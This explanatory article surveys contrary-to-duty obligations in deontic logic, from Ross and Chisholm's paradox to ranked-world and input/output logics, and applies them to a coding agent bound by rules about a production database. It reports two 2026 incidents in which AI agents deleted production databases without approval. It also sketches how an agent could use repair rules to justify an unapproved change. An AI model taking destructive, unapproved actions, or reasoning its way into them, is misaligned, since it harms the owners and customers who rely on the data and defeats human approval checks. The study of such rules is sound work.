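# Contrary-to-duty obligations: what an AI agent ought to do after it has broken a rule

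## Duties, breaches and the first formal logic of obligation (1930 to 1963)

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only when an agent has violated another duty. For example, someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. Logicians have found these duties hard to handle in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. They also matter to anyone who writes rules for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computer systems for a user), because these agents sometimes break their rules.

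Suppose that a coding agent has access to a company's production database, the live one on which the customers depend, and works under three rules:

1. The agent must not change the production database without approval.
2. If it has done so, it must restore the data.
3. If it cannot restore them, it must tell the owner which data are lost.

The ban on unapproved changes is a primary obligation, meaning that it holds before anything has gone wrong. A violation occurs when an agent fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden. The duties to restore and to tell are contrary-to-duty obligations, or secondary obligations, which apply only to an agent that has made an unapproved change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that such rules are needed because most people sometimes neglect a primary duty, and what they do next still matters.

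Similar cases have occurred in practice. On 24 April 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with one call to the firm's cloud provider. For this, Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites the founder, Jer Crane, whose account is the basis for the press coverage. Attempts to restore the data largely failed. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the newest surviving restore point was months old. When the staff confronted the agent, it listed the rules it had broken and conceded that it should have asked first. The passage quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) does not list the missing records. Antipov (2026), in *«База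 данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a second case, from July 2026, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, then announced that the database was gone and that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data.

Crane complained that the cloud provider had no confirmation step. Such a step could have served as a veto, a mechanism that blocks an agent's action before it takes effect. The same three rules could apply to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. A veto helps the agent keep the primary obligation, but by itself it does nothing for a database that is already empty. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken make a similar distinction for computer systems in general. They say that designers often do best to make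 misuse physically impossible, but that where users would resist such a rigid system, designers have to detect misuse instead, and the policies are then genuine norms, which people can violate.

### Amends, exceptions and ordinary conditions

The phrase "making amends" covers several different acts. If the agent restores the deleted rows from a backup, it repairs the damage. If it stops its script before a second table is emptied, it limits the harm, but the first table stays empty. If it sends the owner a list of the missing bookings, it reports the damage. If it apologizes, it also acknowledges wrongdoing. If the owner withdraws the agent's access as a penalty, that is punishment. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent could restore everything without telling the owner that anything had happened. The three rules above would allow this, since they require the agent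 to tell the owner only if restoring fails, though many owners would want a stricter rule.

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once a rule has been broken, whereas an exception means that the rule was not broken at all. Suppose the company adds that the agent may change the database without approval during a declared outage. An agent that does so in an outage has broken no rule and has no duty to restore the data. On an ordinary day it has broken the ban, even if it later restores every row. Prakken and Sergot illustrate this with the regulations for a holiday cottage, which say that there must be no fence, but that if there is one, it must be white. A white fence is still forbidden. They therefore object to treating breaches with logics made for reasoning about exceptions, because such logics fail to distinguish the two, as Repplinger summarises the point in *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*.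 An agent that mistook the duty to restore for an exception would treat unapproved changes as permitted as long as it reversed them.

The ban also remains in force after the breach. A restore is itself a change to the production database, so the agent needs approval for it. In this example, the duty to restore includes approval for the restore but for no other change.

An ordinary conditional duty, such as "If the agent changes a table with approval, it must update the documentation", has the same grammar as the duty to restore, but its condition does not involve breaking a rule. The word "if" does not show whether a condition is forbidden, so a formal language for these rules must record that somewhere.

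### Ross on reparation

The British philosopher W. D. Ross was an early proponent of the idea in moral theory. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argues against the view that an act is right just when it produces the most good, and instead lists several kinds of *prima facie* duty. A *prima facie* duty is a feature of an act that would make the act one's duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. Some of these duties arise from the agent's own past acts. A promise creates a duty of fidelity, and what Ross calls "a previous wrongful act" creates a duty of reparation.

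Ross thinks that recognizing only a duty to produce the most good misses the personal character of duty. If that were the only duty, the agent that emptied the database would owe the owner no more than any other program with access to the backups, since each could do some good by restoring the data. For him, having done a wrong is a reason in its own right, and he finds he cannot reduce it to the reason a promise gives. He offers no proof of such principles and says that none is possible, since he takes them to be self-evident. This gives little help to a reader who does not share his conviction, though the conviction is common.

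Ross also describes a case that fits neither the exception nor the violation. Someone may rightly break a trivial promise to relieve another person's distress. Ross says that the *prima facie* duty to keep the promise remains, and that the person feels compunction, though not shame, and ought to make it up to the promisee somehow. The person owes amends but has not acted wrongly on the whole, so not every duty to make up for something is contrary-to-duty in the strict sense. An AI agent that rightly cut off a customer's session to stop an attack might also owe that customer amends.

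Ross does not list reporting as a separate duty. The closest he comes is the implicit promise not to tell lies, which he places under fidelity. That promise rules out a false account of the lost data, but it is less clear that it requires the agent to volunteer a true one.

### Standard deontic logic

Ross wrote in prose and said that no principle lets one deduce what to do in a particular case. The symbolic study of obligation began to grow quickly in 1951 with a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In the 1956 reprint of that paper, *Deontic Logic*, permission is the only undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. Von Wright adds a Principle of Permission: for any act, either it or its negation is permitted, or both are. It follows that no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

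Von Wright also had a formula for conditional duty, in which doing A commits us to doing B if the implication from A to B is obligatory. Making a promise, for example, commits us to keeping it. The formula amounts to a ban on doing A without B, and it fails when A is itself forbidden. If the agent may not make an unapproved change at all, then it may not make one without restoring the data, and it may not make one without wiping the logs. By this definition, the unapproved change commits the agent both to restoring the data and to wiping the logs. Von Wright introduced a special operator for conditional obligation, in another paper of 1956, to deal with results like this. In a footnote, he credits Aquinas with observing that a man may face a choice between forbidden alternatives, but only because of his own earlier wrong act.

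Two changes to von Wright's system produced what logicians now call standard deontic logic, as Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, recount. The operator O now applies to whole sentences, where von Wright had applied it to names of acts, so that Op reads "it is obligatory that p". And every theorem of the logic counts as obligatory, which von Wright had declined to assume. On top of ordinary propositional logic the system has two axioms:

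- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p

The first principle is that obligation distributes over implication. If the agent ought to migrate a table, and it ought to be that the agent makes a backup if it migrates the table, then the agent ought to make a backup. The second principle is that p and not-p are never both obligatory, so no consistent set of rules requires the agent both to keep a table and not to keep it.

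The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everyone meets every obligation that holds in the original world. Op is true in a world if p is true in all of its ideal alternatives. Every world has at least one ideal alternative, which guarantees the second axiom. The actual world need not be one of its own ideal alternatives, so the logic allows obligations to be broken. If c stands for "the agent changes the production database without approval", then O¬c and c can both be true, and together they describe a violation.

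Let t stand for "the agent tells the owner which data it destroyed in an unapproved change". Nobody can truthfully report such a change unless it took place, so t implies c, and by contraposition ¬c implies ¬t. If this implication counts as a theorem, it is obligatory, and distribution turns O¬c into O¬t, which means the agent ought not to make the report. In terms of worlds, no ideal world contains the unapproved change, so none contains a report of it. But the third rule requires Ot once the data are beyond recovery, and adding Ot yields a contradiction by the second axiom.

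Hilpinen and McNamara trace the puzzle to Peter of Poitiers in the twelfth century, who remarked that a sinner who repents is guilty of sin, yet someone who wills to repent does not thereby will to be guilty. Arthur Prior revived it in 1958 as the Good Samaritan paradox, in which the duty to help a man whom robbers have attacked seems to imply that the robbers ought to have attacked him. Describing the duty by its result partly solves the problem. "Tonight the database holds the owner's data" may well be true in the ideal worlds, so O can apply to it without creating the paradox. This works for repair but not for reporting or apologising, because those acts have no point in a world without the breach.

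Few logicians accept all of the standard system, despite its name. Hilpinen and McNamara judge that most researchers would deny that at least one of its theses is a logical truth, on some prominent reading of O. Researchers still compare other systems against it.

### Anderson's reduction

The American logician Alan Ross Anderson tried to do without a primitive notion of obligation. McNamara and Prakken cite his paper of 1958; Hilpinen and McNamara date the schema to 1956. According to Smiley's *Relative necessity* (online edition 2014), Anderson defined a forbidden action as one whose commission entails the application of some unspecified sanction, and an obligatory action as one whose omission does. With □ for "necessarily" and S for the sanction, the definition is

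Op = □(¬p → S)

together with the assumption ¬□S, that the sanction is not inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also gives S a more neutral reading, on which it means only that someone has violated some normative demand. That reading suits the many duties for which nobody has a right to punish.

The standard axioms follow from the reduction by ordinary modal reasoning. For example, p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. If they were, not-p would necessarily bring about S, and so would p. Since one of them must hold, S would be inevitable, which contradicts the assumption that S is avoidable.

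In the database example, the ban on unapproved changes becomes □(c → S). To add a duty to restore the data, one would write □((c ∧ ¬r) → S), where r stands for "the agent restores the data". This means that a change without a restore brings S. But the ban already implies this, since c alone is enough for S, so the new rule adds nothing. Nor can one add that a restore lifts the sanction, □((c ∧ r) → ¬S), because together with the ban this makes it impossible for the agent to change the database without approval and then restore it. Assuming the agent has broken no other rule, the outcomes are as follows:

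| What the agent does | Single S | A separate constant for each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no unapproved change | false | none true |
| Makes one, restores the data | true | S₁ |
| Makes one, does not restore, tells the owner | true | S₁, S₂ |
| Makes one, does not restore, stays silent | true | S₁, S₂, S₃ |

An agent that has made an unapproved change and considers only S has no reason to do anything further. Separate constants easily fix this defect, but they do not determine which breaches are worse than others, or whether S₁ should weigh less once the agent has put the data back.

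The word "necessarily" raises a deeper difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from the reduction the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. If "possible" means "still possible now", the ban lapses the moment the agent breaks it, because nothing can now make it true that the agent never made the change. In a case like that of PocketOS, where no recent backup survived, the duty to restore everything also lapses. If "possible" has no reference to time, both duties remain, but the formula then leaves out what the agent can still do after the breach, which is the subject of the second and third rules. Anderson's definition also deals with only one obligation at a time. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm considered a primary duty, two conditional duties and a breach together, and asked whether the standard logic could state them.

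## Chisholm's paradox and the gentle murder case (1963 to 1984)

Chisholm set out his example in a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*. It concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
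4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 1 states the primary obligation, and sentence 3 states the contrary-to-duty obligation. Sentence 2 is also conditional, but its condition is that Jones does what he should. Sentence 3 makes sense because neighbours who expect Jones will not look for anyone else.

A translation of these sentences into a formal language should be consistent, since the story describes a possible situation, and the sentences should be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. For example, someone might agree that Jones ought to go, yet think that if he stays at home he may as well promise to come, to keep the neighbours' spirits up. This person accepts sentence 1 and rejects sentence 3, so sentence 3 does not follow from sentence 1. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) uses the same two requirements for its own version, in which Arabella ought to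 buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys it.

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The first four lines below are the most natural translation into standard deontic logic. The rest of the derivation uses that logic's two axioms and modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p and "if p then q".

| Line | Formula | Justification |
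|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(g → t) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬g | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) | axiom: obligation distributes over implication |
| 6 | Og → Ot | modus ponens, lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | Ot | modus ponens, lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬t | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Ot → ¬O¬t | axiom: obligations never conflict |
| 10 | ¬O¬t | modus ponens, lines 7 and 9 |

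Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, so the translation fails the demand for consistency.

Some philosophers reject the axiom in line 9 because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. Rejecting it removes the contradiction but leaves both Ot and O¬t, and Jones does not seem to be in a dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two together make everything obligatory and everything forbidden. For any sentence q, the formula t → (¬t → q) is a theorem of propositional logic, so it counts as obligatory, and distributing O over it twice gives Ot → (O¬t → Oq). Jones would therefore have a duty to burn down his neighbours' house and a duty not to. McNamara and Prakken say they know of nobody who has proposed accepting conflicting obligations as a way out of Chisholm's paradox.

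### Rewriting the conditionals

The natural translation of the two conditional duties applies the operator O to the whole conditional in sentence 2, but only to the second half of the conditional in sentence 3. The English wording suggests this difference, but the wording may be just a matter of style, and one can try giving both sentences the same form.

Suppose we formalize sentence 2 as g → Ot. The arrow is material implication, which is true whenever its first half is false. Jones does not go, so g → Ot is true whatever his duties are, and sentence 2 now follows from sentence 4. The formula g → O¬t also follows. The fact that Jones stayed at home would therefore imply both that he ought to call if he goes and that he ought not to call if he goes.

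Suppose instead that we write sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t). The formula g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem of propositional logic, and distributing O over it gives Og → O(¬g → ¬t). Sentence 3 now follows from sentence 1, and so does its opposite, O(¬g → t). Jones goes in every ideal world, so any condition on what he does if he stays at home is trivially met there. Von Wright's 1951 formula for commitment failed for the same reason.

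These changes give four combinations, with Og and ¬g the same in each:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Fault | Derivable duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | inconsistent | to tell, and not to tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 | not to tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 | to tell |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 | none |

The second row looks the most promising because it gives the advice Jones needs, but it also contains Og. In standard deontic logic, Og and O¬t together yield O(g ∧ ¬t), a duty to go without telling the neighbours, which sentence 2 was supposed to rule out. Prakken and Sergot call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

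*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes a course that uses these failures as an exercise. Chisholm's sentences are entered into a proof assistant, a program that checks and searches for formal proofs, and the standard translations turn out to be inconsistent or redundant. Nearly everyone in the field now accepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no combination of a simple O and material implication can express sentence 3, but they disagree about what to add.

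### Two kinds of detachment

The disagreement is largely about which half of the contradiction to keep. Logicians write O(q|p) for "if p, it ought to be that q", which leaves open how the conditional works inside. Two rules would lead from such a conditional duty to a plain one:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

Jones does not go, and if he does not go he ought not to tell, so by factual detachment (line 8 of the derivation above) he ought not to tell. But he ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell, so by deontic detachment (lines 5 to 7) he ought to tell.

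Factual detachment seems to be the whole point of having conditional rules. A company that tells its agent to restore the data after an unapproved change expects the agent, if it makes such a change, to conclude that it must restore the data. Logicians who reject factual detachment have to explain what use a conditional duty is if it never becomes an unconditional one, a challenge raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*.

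Deontic detachment is attractive for a different reason. Jones would probably phone before he set out, when he may not have decided whether to go, but he ought to go and the call is part of doing it properly. It would also be strange if he could avoid the duty to call just by planning to stay at home, since one wrong does not usually excuse a person from the duties that came with the right act.

But if Jones is certain to stay at home, phoning would make things worse, because his neighbours would then wait for help that is not coming. Defenders of factual detachment therefore hold that deontic detachment shows only what ought to happen in ideal circumstances and gives no guidance to someone who has already departed from them.

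Loewer and Belzer argue that no extension of standard deontic logic can keep both deontic and factual detachment and still treat Chisholm's sentences as consistent. They think the two rules belong to different notions of obligation. Logics with deontic detachment seem to them to describe *prima facie* duties, which further facts can defeat, and logics with factual detachment to describe the duties an agent actually has. They want a solution to explain why both inferences are plausible. Their own attaches times to duties, so that Arabella at first ought to call her grandmother, but ought not to call once she is determined not to visit.

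Appealing to time cannot fully resolve the paradox, though. The same Stanford supplement adapts an example from Prakken and Sergot about the rules of a residential neighbourhood. There ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. These four sentences have the same pattern as Chisholm's, but they mention no actions and no order of events.

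Saint Croix and Thomason think that the paradox has no definitive solution because it is several problems. One is how to formalise a conditional "ought", and another is that the meaning of a plain "ought" depends on context. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, distinguishes ought-statements that serve as rules from those that express a judgment. In the database example, "If the agent has made an unapproved change, it must restore the data" is a rule that holds even if no agent ever makes such a change, while "The agent ought to restore the data" is a judgment about a particular agent at a particular time.

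### Forrester's gentle murderer

In 1984 James Forrester published a case that poses a harder problem for factual detachment. He imagined a legal system that forbids all murder but treats a violent murder as worse than a gentle one. In the short version of his argument, Smith murders Jones (a different Jones from Chisholm's). Here m stands for "Smith murders Jones" and m′ for "Smith murders Jones gently".

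| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬m | Smith ought not to murder Jones |
| 2 | m → Om′ | if he does, he ought to do it gently |
| 3 | m | he does |
| 4 | Om′ | modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | m′ → m | murdering gently entails murdering |
| 6 | Om′ → Om | inheritance, line 5 |
| 7 | Om | modus ponens, lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬O¬m | obligations never conflict, line 7 |

Line 8 contradicts line 1. Inheritance is the principle that whatever logically follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. Standard deontic logic contains this principle because it counts theorems as obligatory and distributes O over implication. Line 7 would be a bad result even without the contradiction, since it means that Smith acquires a duty to murder Jones by murdering him.

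This argument needs only a ban, a rule about how to break the ban, a breach, and the fact that a gentle murder is a murder. It needs nothing like Chisholm's second sentence. Some answers to Chisholm do not work here. Smith's two duties concern the same act at the same time, so assigning them different times does not separate them. It is also hard to accept that the ban on murder is merely ideal and does not bind a man who is about to commit one. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) reports that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called the case the deepest paradox of deontic logic in a 1985 talk.

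Forrester suspected that inheritance was at fault. Giving it up blocks line 6, but line 4 remains, and Smith still has a duty to murder Jones gently. The change also has a serious drawback, because logics without inheritance generally can't get from the database agent's duty to migrate a table to its duty to make the accompanying backup.

### The scope reply

Sinnott-Armstrong's *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* (1985) locates the mistake in the scope of "ought", or how much of the sentence the word governs. On this view, line 2 means that if Smith commits a murder, that murder ought to be gentle, not that he ought to commit a gentle murder. McNamara and Prakken, who connect this diagnosis with Castañeda, describe it as placing only the gentleness within the scope of O and leaving the murder outside.

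One way to formalize this is to name the event e, put "e is a murder" outside the operator, and write the duty as O(e is gentle). A gentle event need not be a murder, so "e is gentle" does not entail "e is a murder", and inheritance does not yield O(e is a murder). Many philosophers accept a similar answer to Prior's Good Samaritan, in which the duty covers the helping but not the robbery.

The scope reply explains well what the English sentence means, but it is less clear what makes O(e is gentle) true. In the usual possible-worlds interpretation, e must be gentle in every ideal world, but no ideal world contains a murder. In those worlds, e either does not happen or is not a murder, so they don't show how Smith should commit a murder. Anyone who accepts the scope reply still has to specify which less-than-ideal worlds matter.

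The reply also does not help with Chisholm's set. Telling the neighbours is a separate act from going rather than a manner of going, and the derivation of Ot and O¬t does not rely on either act entailing the other. McNamara and Prakken see good reason to think that the two paradoxes have a common source in conditional norms. If they are right, an answer that works only for adverbs does not address that source.

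Forrester had expected a reply of this sort and thought he could block it. In Joaquin's fuller reconstruction, the second premise is O(m → m′), and a further principle, O(p → q) → (p → Oq), turns it into m → Om′. Joaquin counts this principle as standard, but *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (Robinson, online edition 2010) more accurately lists a principle of "adverbial detachment" separately from standard deontic logic. The principle as Joaquin prints it is far too strong, because it implies that whatever happens ought to happen. Substituting p for q gives O(p → p) → (p → Op), and O(p → p) holds because p → p is a theorem. The principle therefore cannot rule out the scope reply. The paradox does not depend on the principle, though, because one can start from m → Om′ directly, as the short version does.

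Joaquin argues that "ought" applies to imperatives, such as "Smith, do not murder Jones", and that the paradox is ill-formed because it applies the word to descriptions. But he allows that one imperative can entail another. For example, "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". By the same reasoning, "murder Jones gently" would seem to entail "murder Jones", which brings back the inference that causes the paradox. He notes that by 2023 philosophers had reached no consensus on the right solution.

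### Chisholm's set for the database agent

The three rules for the database agent do not yet have Chisholm's full pattern, because none of them covers an agent that has behaved well. A sensible company would add one. Restoring a healthy database from last night's backup would wipe out today's bookings, so an agent that has made no unapproved change should not run a restore. With c for "the agent changes the production database without approval" and r for "the agent runs a restore", the set is:

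1. O¬c: the agent ought not to make an unapproved change.
2. O(¬c → ¬r): it ought to be that if it makes no such change, it runs no restore.
3. c → Or: if it makes such a change, it ought to run a restore.
4. c: it has made such a change.

Deontic detachment gives O¬r from the first two formulas, and factual detachment gives Or from the last two.

Researchers have tested a close parallel to Chisholm's paradox with automated provers, using the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation requires lawful processing of personal data, and it requires the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to erase them if the processing was unlawful. To complete Chisholm's pattern, the example also needs a duty not to erase lawfully processed data, and a case of unlawful processing. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) encodes such a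 set in standard deontic logic, and a prover found a contradiction in it within a few milliseconds. When queried, the prover also found a proof of an obligation to kill Mary, a person with no connection to the case. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018), provers derived the duty to erase the data, as a lawyer would expect. But the same rules are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, so under that logic a prover could also derive the opposite duty, and its correct answer would be no guide to what the controller should do.

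A database agent that relied on such a prover could likewise prove that it ought to restore the data, that it ought not to restore it, and that it ought to wipe the logs.

A simpler program might store Or and O¬r without drawing further conclusions from them. It could detect the clash, stop and ask the owner, and record the original breach. Database designers already use rules that stored data can violate, which McNamara and Prakken call soft integrity constraints. For example, a library's database may include the rule that readers ought to return books within three weeks and still hold the record of a book that is a month late.

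But no action satisfies both conclusions, because the program must either run the restore or not run it. It also could not choose between them by inspecting the formulas, since neither includes a weight, a time or a record of where it came from. If the program acted on whichever conclusion it reached first, its behavior would depend on the order in which it happened to apply its rules. Stopping to ask is not neutral either, because the program complies with O¬r while it waits.

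If the program kept the derivations, it could be set to prefer Or, which depends on what actually happened, over O¬r, which depends on a duty it has already broken. That gives the right result in this case. But suppose the company also has a rule that any unapproved change ought to take place at night, when few customers are online. If the program treats its own plan to make an unapproved change as a fact, factual detachment gives it a duty to make the change at night, and by inheritance a duty to make the change. It could then justify the change by citing a rule meant to limit the damage from such changes.

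## Logics that rank imperfect situations (1969 to 2026)

Standard deontic logic divides situations into ideal and imperfect ones. Once the database agent has made an unapproved change, every situation it can still reach is imperfect, and the logic cannot rank the one in which it restores the data above the others. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson replaced this division with a ranking, in which one imperfect situation can be better than another.

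Hansson's basic notion is conditional obligation, written O(p|q) and read "p is obligatory given q". Hansson ranks all possible worlds from best to worst, allowing ties. O(p|q) is true if p holds in all the best of the worlds where q holds. A plain duty, Op, is short for O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is any sentence that is always true, so plain duties depend on the best worlds overall.

Chisholm's story allows four combinations of going and telling, which one might rank like this:

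| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell the neighbours he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

Each of Chisholm's sentences can be true on this ranking:

1. O(g|⊤): the best combination overall is rank 1, where Jones goes.
2. O(t|g): Jones goes at ranks 1 and 2, and he tells at the better of the two.
3. O(¬t|¬g): Jones stays at home at ranks 3 and 4, and he does not tell at the better of the two.
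4. ¬g: the actual world is at rank 3 or rank 4.

The set is therefore consistent, and its sentences are independent. Exchanging ranks 3 and 4 makes only sentence 3 false, exchanging ranks 1 and 2 makes only sentence 2 false, and moving rank 3 to the top makes only sentence 1 false. Sentence 4 is false in any world where Jones goes. The sentences determine only part of the ranking. Going and telling must come first, and staying at home silently must rank above staying at home after a false promise, but going unannounced could come second, third or last.

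Ranking worlds also handles Forrester's murderer. Worlds without a murder come first, then those with a gentle murder, then those with a violent one. Smith ought not to murder Jones, and given that he does, he ought to do it gently. By inheritance, given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him. No unconditional duty to murder follows from this terrible-sounding conclusion, which is just an instance of O(q|q). That formula is true for every possible q because the best q-worlds are all q-worlds.

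A ranking also orders the breaches, which Anderson's separate constants for each rule did not. For the database agent, the company could rank worlds without an unapproved change first, then worlds where the agent restores the data, then worlds where the data are lost and the agent tells the owner, and last worlds where it stays silent.

The American philosopher David Lewis, who worked on the same kind of semantics in 1973 and 1974, dropped the assumption that there is always a best world. Suppose that after a breach it is always better to tell the owner sooner, and that there is no soonest possible moment. Then no world is best, so "p holds in all of the best worlds" is trivially true for every p, even if p is that the agent never tells the owner. On Lewis's definition, O(p|q) is true if some world with both p and q is better than every world with q but without p. Telling the owner within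 the hour is then obligatory, and never telling the owner is not.

### An agent that has already failed

Hansson's semantics validates deontic detachment. At rank 1, Jones tells his neighbours he is coming, so O(t|⊤) is true. The semantics does not validate factual detachment, because Jones's staying at home does not change which worlds are best overall. Van der Torre and Tan (2000) point out in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* that a logic of this kind cannot simply add factual detachment, because Forrester's contradiction would return.

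This approach has a drawback when the database agent works out its unconditional duties after a breach. The best worlds contain no unapproved change and no restore, so the agent derives O¬c and O¬r. It is too late to comply with O¬c, and O¬r is bad advice. The useful duty, to restore if an unapproved change has been made, remains conditional, as O(r|c).

The agent could instead look up its duties given everything it knows. With c among the known facts, O(r|c) gives it an instruction. But O(¬c|c) is false, so the ban drops off the agent's list of duties as soon as the agent breaks it. The duties also depend on what the agent enters as known. If it enters its own plan to make an unapproved change, it again gets a duty to make that change at night. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Judith DeCew the view that a condition has to be settled, not merely true, before one can infer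 a plain duty from it. A deletion is not settled while the agent is only planning it.

Another natural inference fails in a ranking too. "Smith ought not to kill Jones" seems to imply "Smith ought not to kill Jones in the morning", which adds a condition to the duty. Van der Torre and Tan want to allow this step whenever the agent can still fulfil the duty under the added condition. Together with inheritance, however, the step rebuilds Chisholm's contradiction:

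1. O(g ∧ t|⊤), from the duties to go and to tell if he goes.
2. O(t|⊤), by inheritance.
3. O(t|¬g), by adding the condition that he stays at home, where he can still tell.
4. O(t ∧ ¬t|¬g), by combining line 3 with the duty not to tell if he stays.

Line 3 is the mistake, because telling was obligatory only as part of going and telling, and line 2 has lost that connection. Van der Torre and Tan require a derivation to add any conditions before it weakens a conclusion. This rule keeps the inference about killing in the morning and blocks line 3. The rule does not supply the missing instruction, since the duties remain conditional.

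### Duties that lapse

One way to turn a conditional duty into a plain instruction is to let the original duty expire. In Daniel Rönnedal's version, given in the Internet Encyclopedia, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturday. In his logic a sentence is true in a world at a time, so a duty can be in force on Monday and gone by Saturday. Until Friday, you ought to keep the promise, and you ought not to apologise on Saturday. Once Friday has passed without your help, you can no longer keep the promise, and from then on you have an unconditional duty to apologise, just as your earlier duty to help was unconditional.

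This suits the database agent well. The agent ought to leave the database alone before its script runs and restore the data afterwards. Planning the change does not make it settled, so the plan creates no duty to make the change at night. The ban on further unapproved changes continues, because only the duty concerning the past change has lapsed.

Temporal logics fit Chisholm's own story less neatly, because Jones would telephone before he set out, when he can still go. Van der Torre and Tan note that these logics usually assume that the condition of a duty comes earlier than the act it requires, and that they must be extended to handle the original paradox. Without such an extension, they imply that Jones ought to telephone and then go, even if he will in fact stay at home.

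The rules about dogs and warning signs pose a deeper problem for the temporal answer because they involve no order in time. The owner could still remove the dog this afternoon, so the ban has not lapsed, yet the sign ought to be up now. A defender of the temporal answer could treat each moment separately. The dog's presence now is already settled, so the duty to have no dog now has lapsed and the duty to have a sign has replaced it, while the duty to have no dog at the next moment still stands. But a dog's presence at any moment is always settled by that moment, so on this view the ban never applies to a dog that is present.

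Hansson's ranking avoids this problem. It ranks having no dog and no sign best, and having a dog with a sign above having a dog without one. Rules for software often have this form. A company might say that its production database must contain no test records, and that any test records in it must carry a label. If there are test records in the database, the agent ought to label them and also ought to remove them, and both duties apply at the same time.

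### Contexts of violation

Prakken and Sergot, who devised examples of this type, argued in 1996 for keeping both duties in force and marking the secondary one with its context. If d means "there is a dog" and s means "there is a sign", the primary duty is O¬d and the secondary duty is O_d s, which means that there ought to be a sign given the imperfect context in which there is a dog. Two duties conflict only if they belong to the same context. A dog owner therefore still violates the ban, but also has a duty to put up a sign, which is marked as second best.

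Van der Torre and Tan observe that if "p ought to be done in context q" means "p ought to be done unless not-q", the reasoning becomes non-monotonic: a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. This reading would bring back the techniques used for exceptions, although Prakken and Sergot had wanted to keep exceptions separate from violations.

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took another route in 2000 and 2001. Makinson held that it makes no sense to call norms true or false, and their input/output logic does not assign them truth values. It treats conditional obligations as rules of inference, as Piazza and Sabatini (2025) explain in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*. Facts go in, and duties come out. A norm is a pair (a, x), which means that x is obligatory given a. Chisholm's three duties become (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), and the input is ¬g. If outputs can serve as further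 inputs, the derivation goes as follows:

1. (⊤, g) yields g.
2. From g, the norm (g, t) yields t.
3. From the input ¬g, the norm (¬g, ¬t) yields ¬t.

The constrained version of the logic avoids this contradiction by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. This excludes the norm (⊤, g), because its output g contradicts the fact ¬g, but keeps the other two. Without g, the norm (g, t) yields nothing, while (¬g, ¬t) still yields ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell.

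The same procedure gives the database agent the duty to restore, and since it does not mention time, it also works for the dog. The primary duty no longer appears in the output, but a program could identify the breach by listing the norms the procedure set aside. If norms clash for reasons other than a breach, there may be several largest sets, and someone has to decide whether a duty must follow from all of them or from just one. The procedure also does not distinguish facts from plans, so an agent that enters its intended change as an input will receive the rules that apply after the change has been made.

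### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones wanted a single logic to yield both the duty that Chisholm's man has failed to meet and the duty he has now. They distinguish two senses in which something can be fixed, either given what the people involved have decided to do or whatever they decide. A conditional duty O(B/A) yields an *actual* obligation to do B if A is fixed in the first sense and both B and its opposite are still open in that sense. It yields an *ideal* obligation to do B if the same conditions hold in the second sense.

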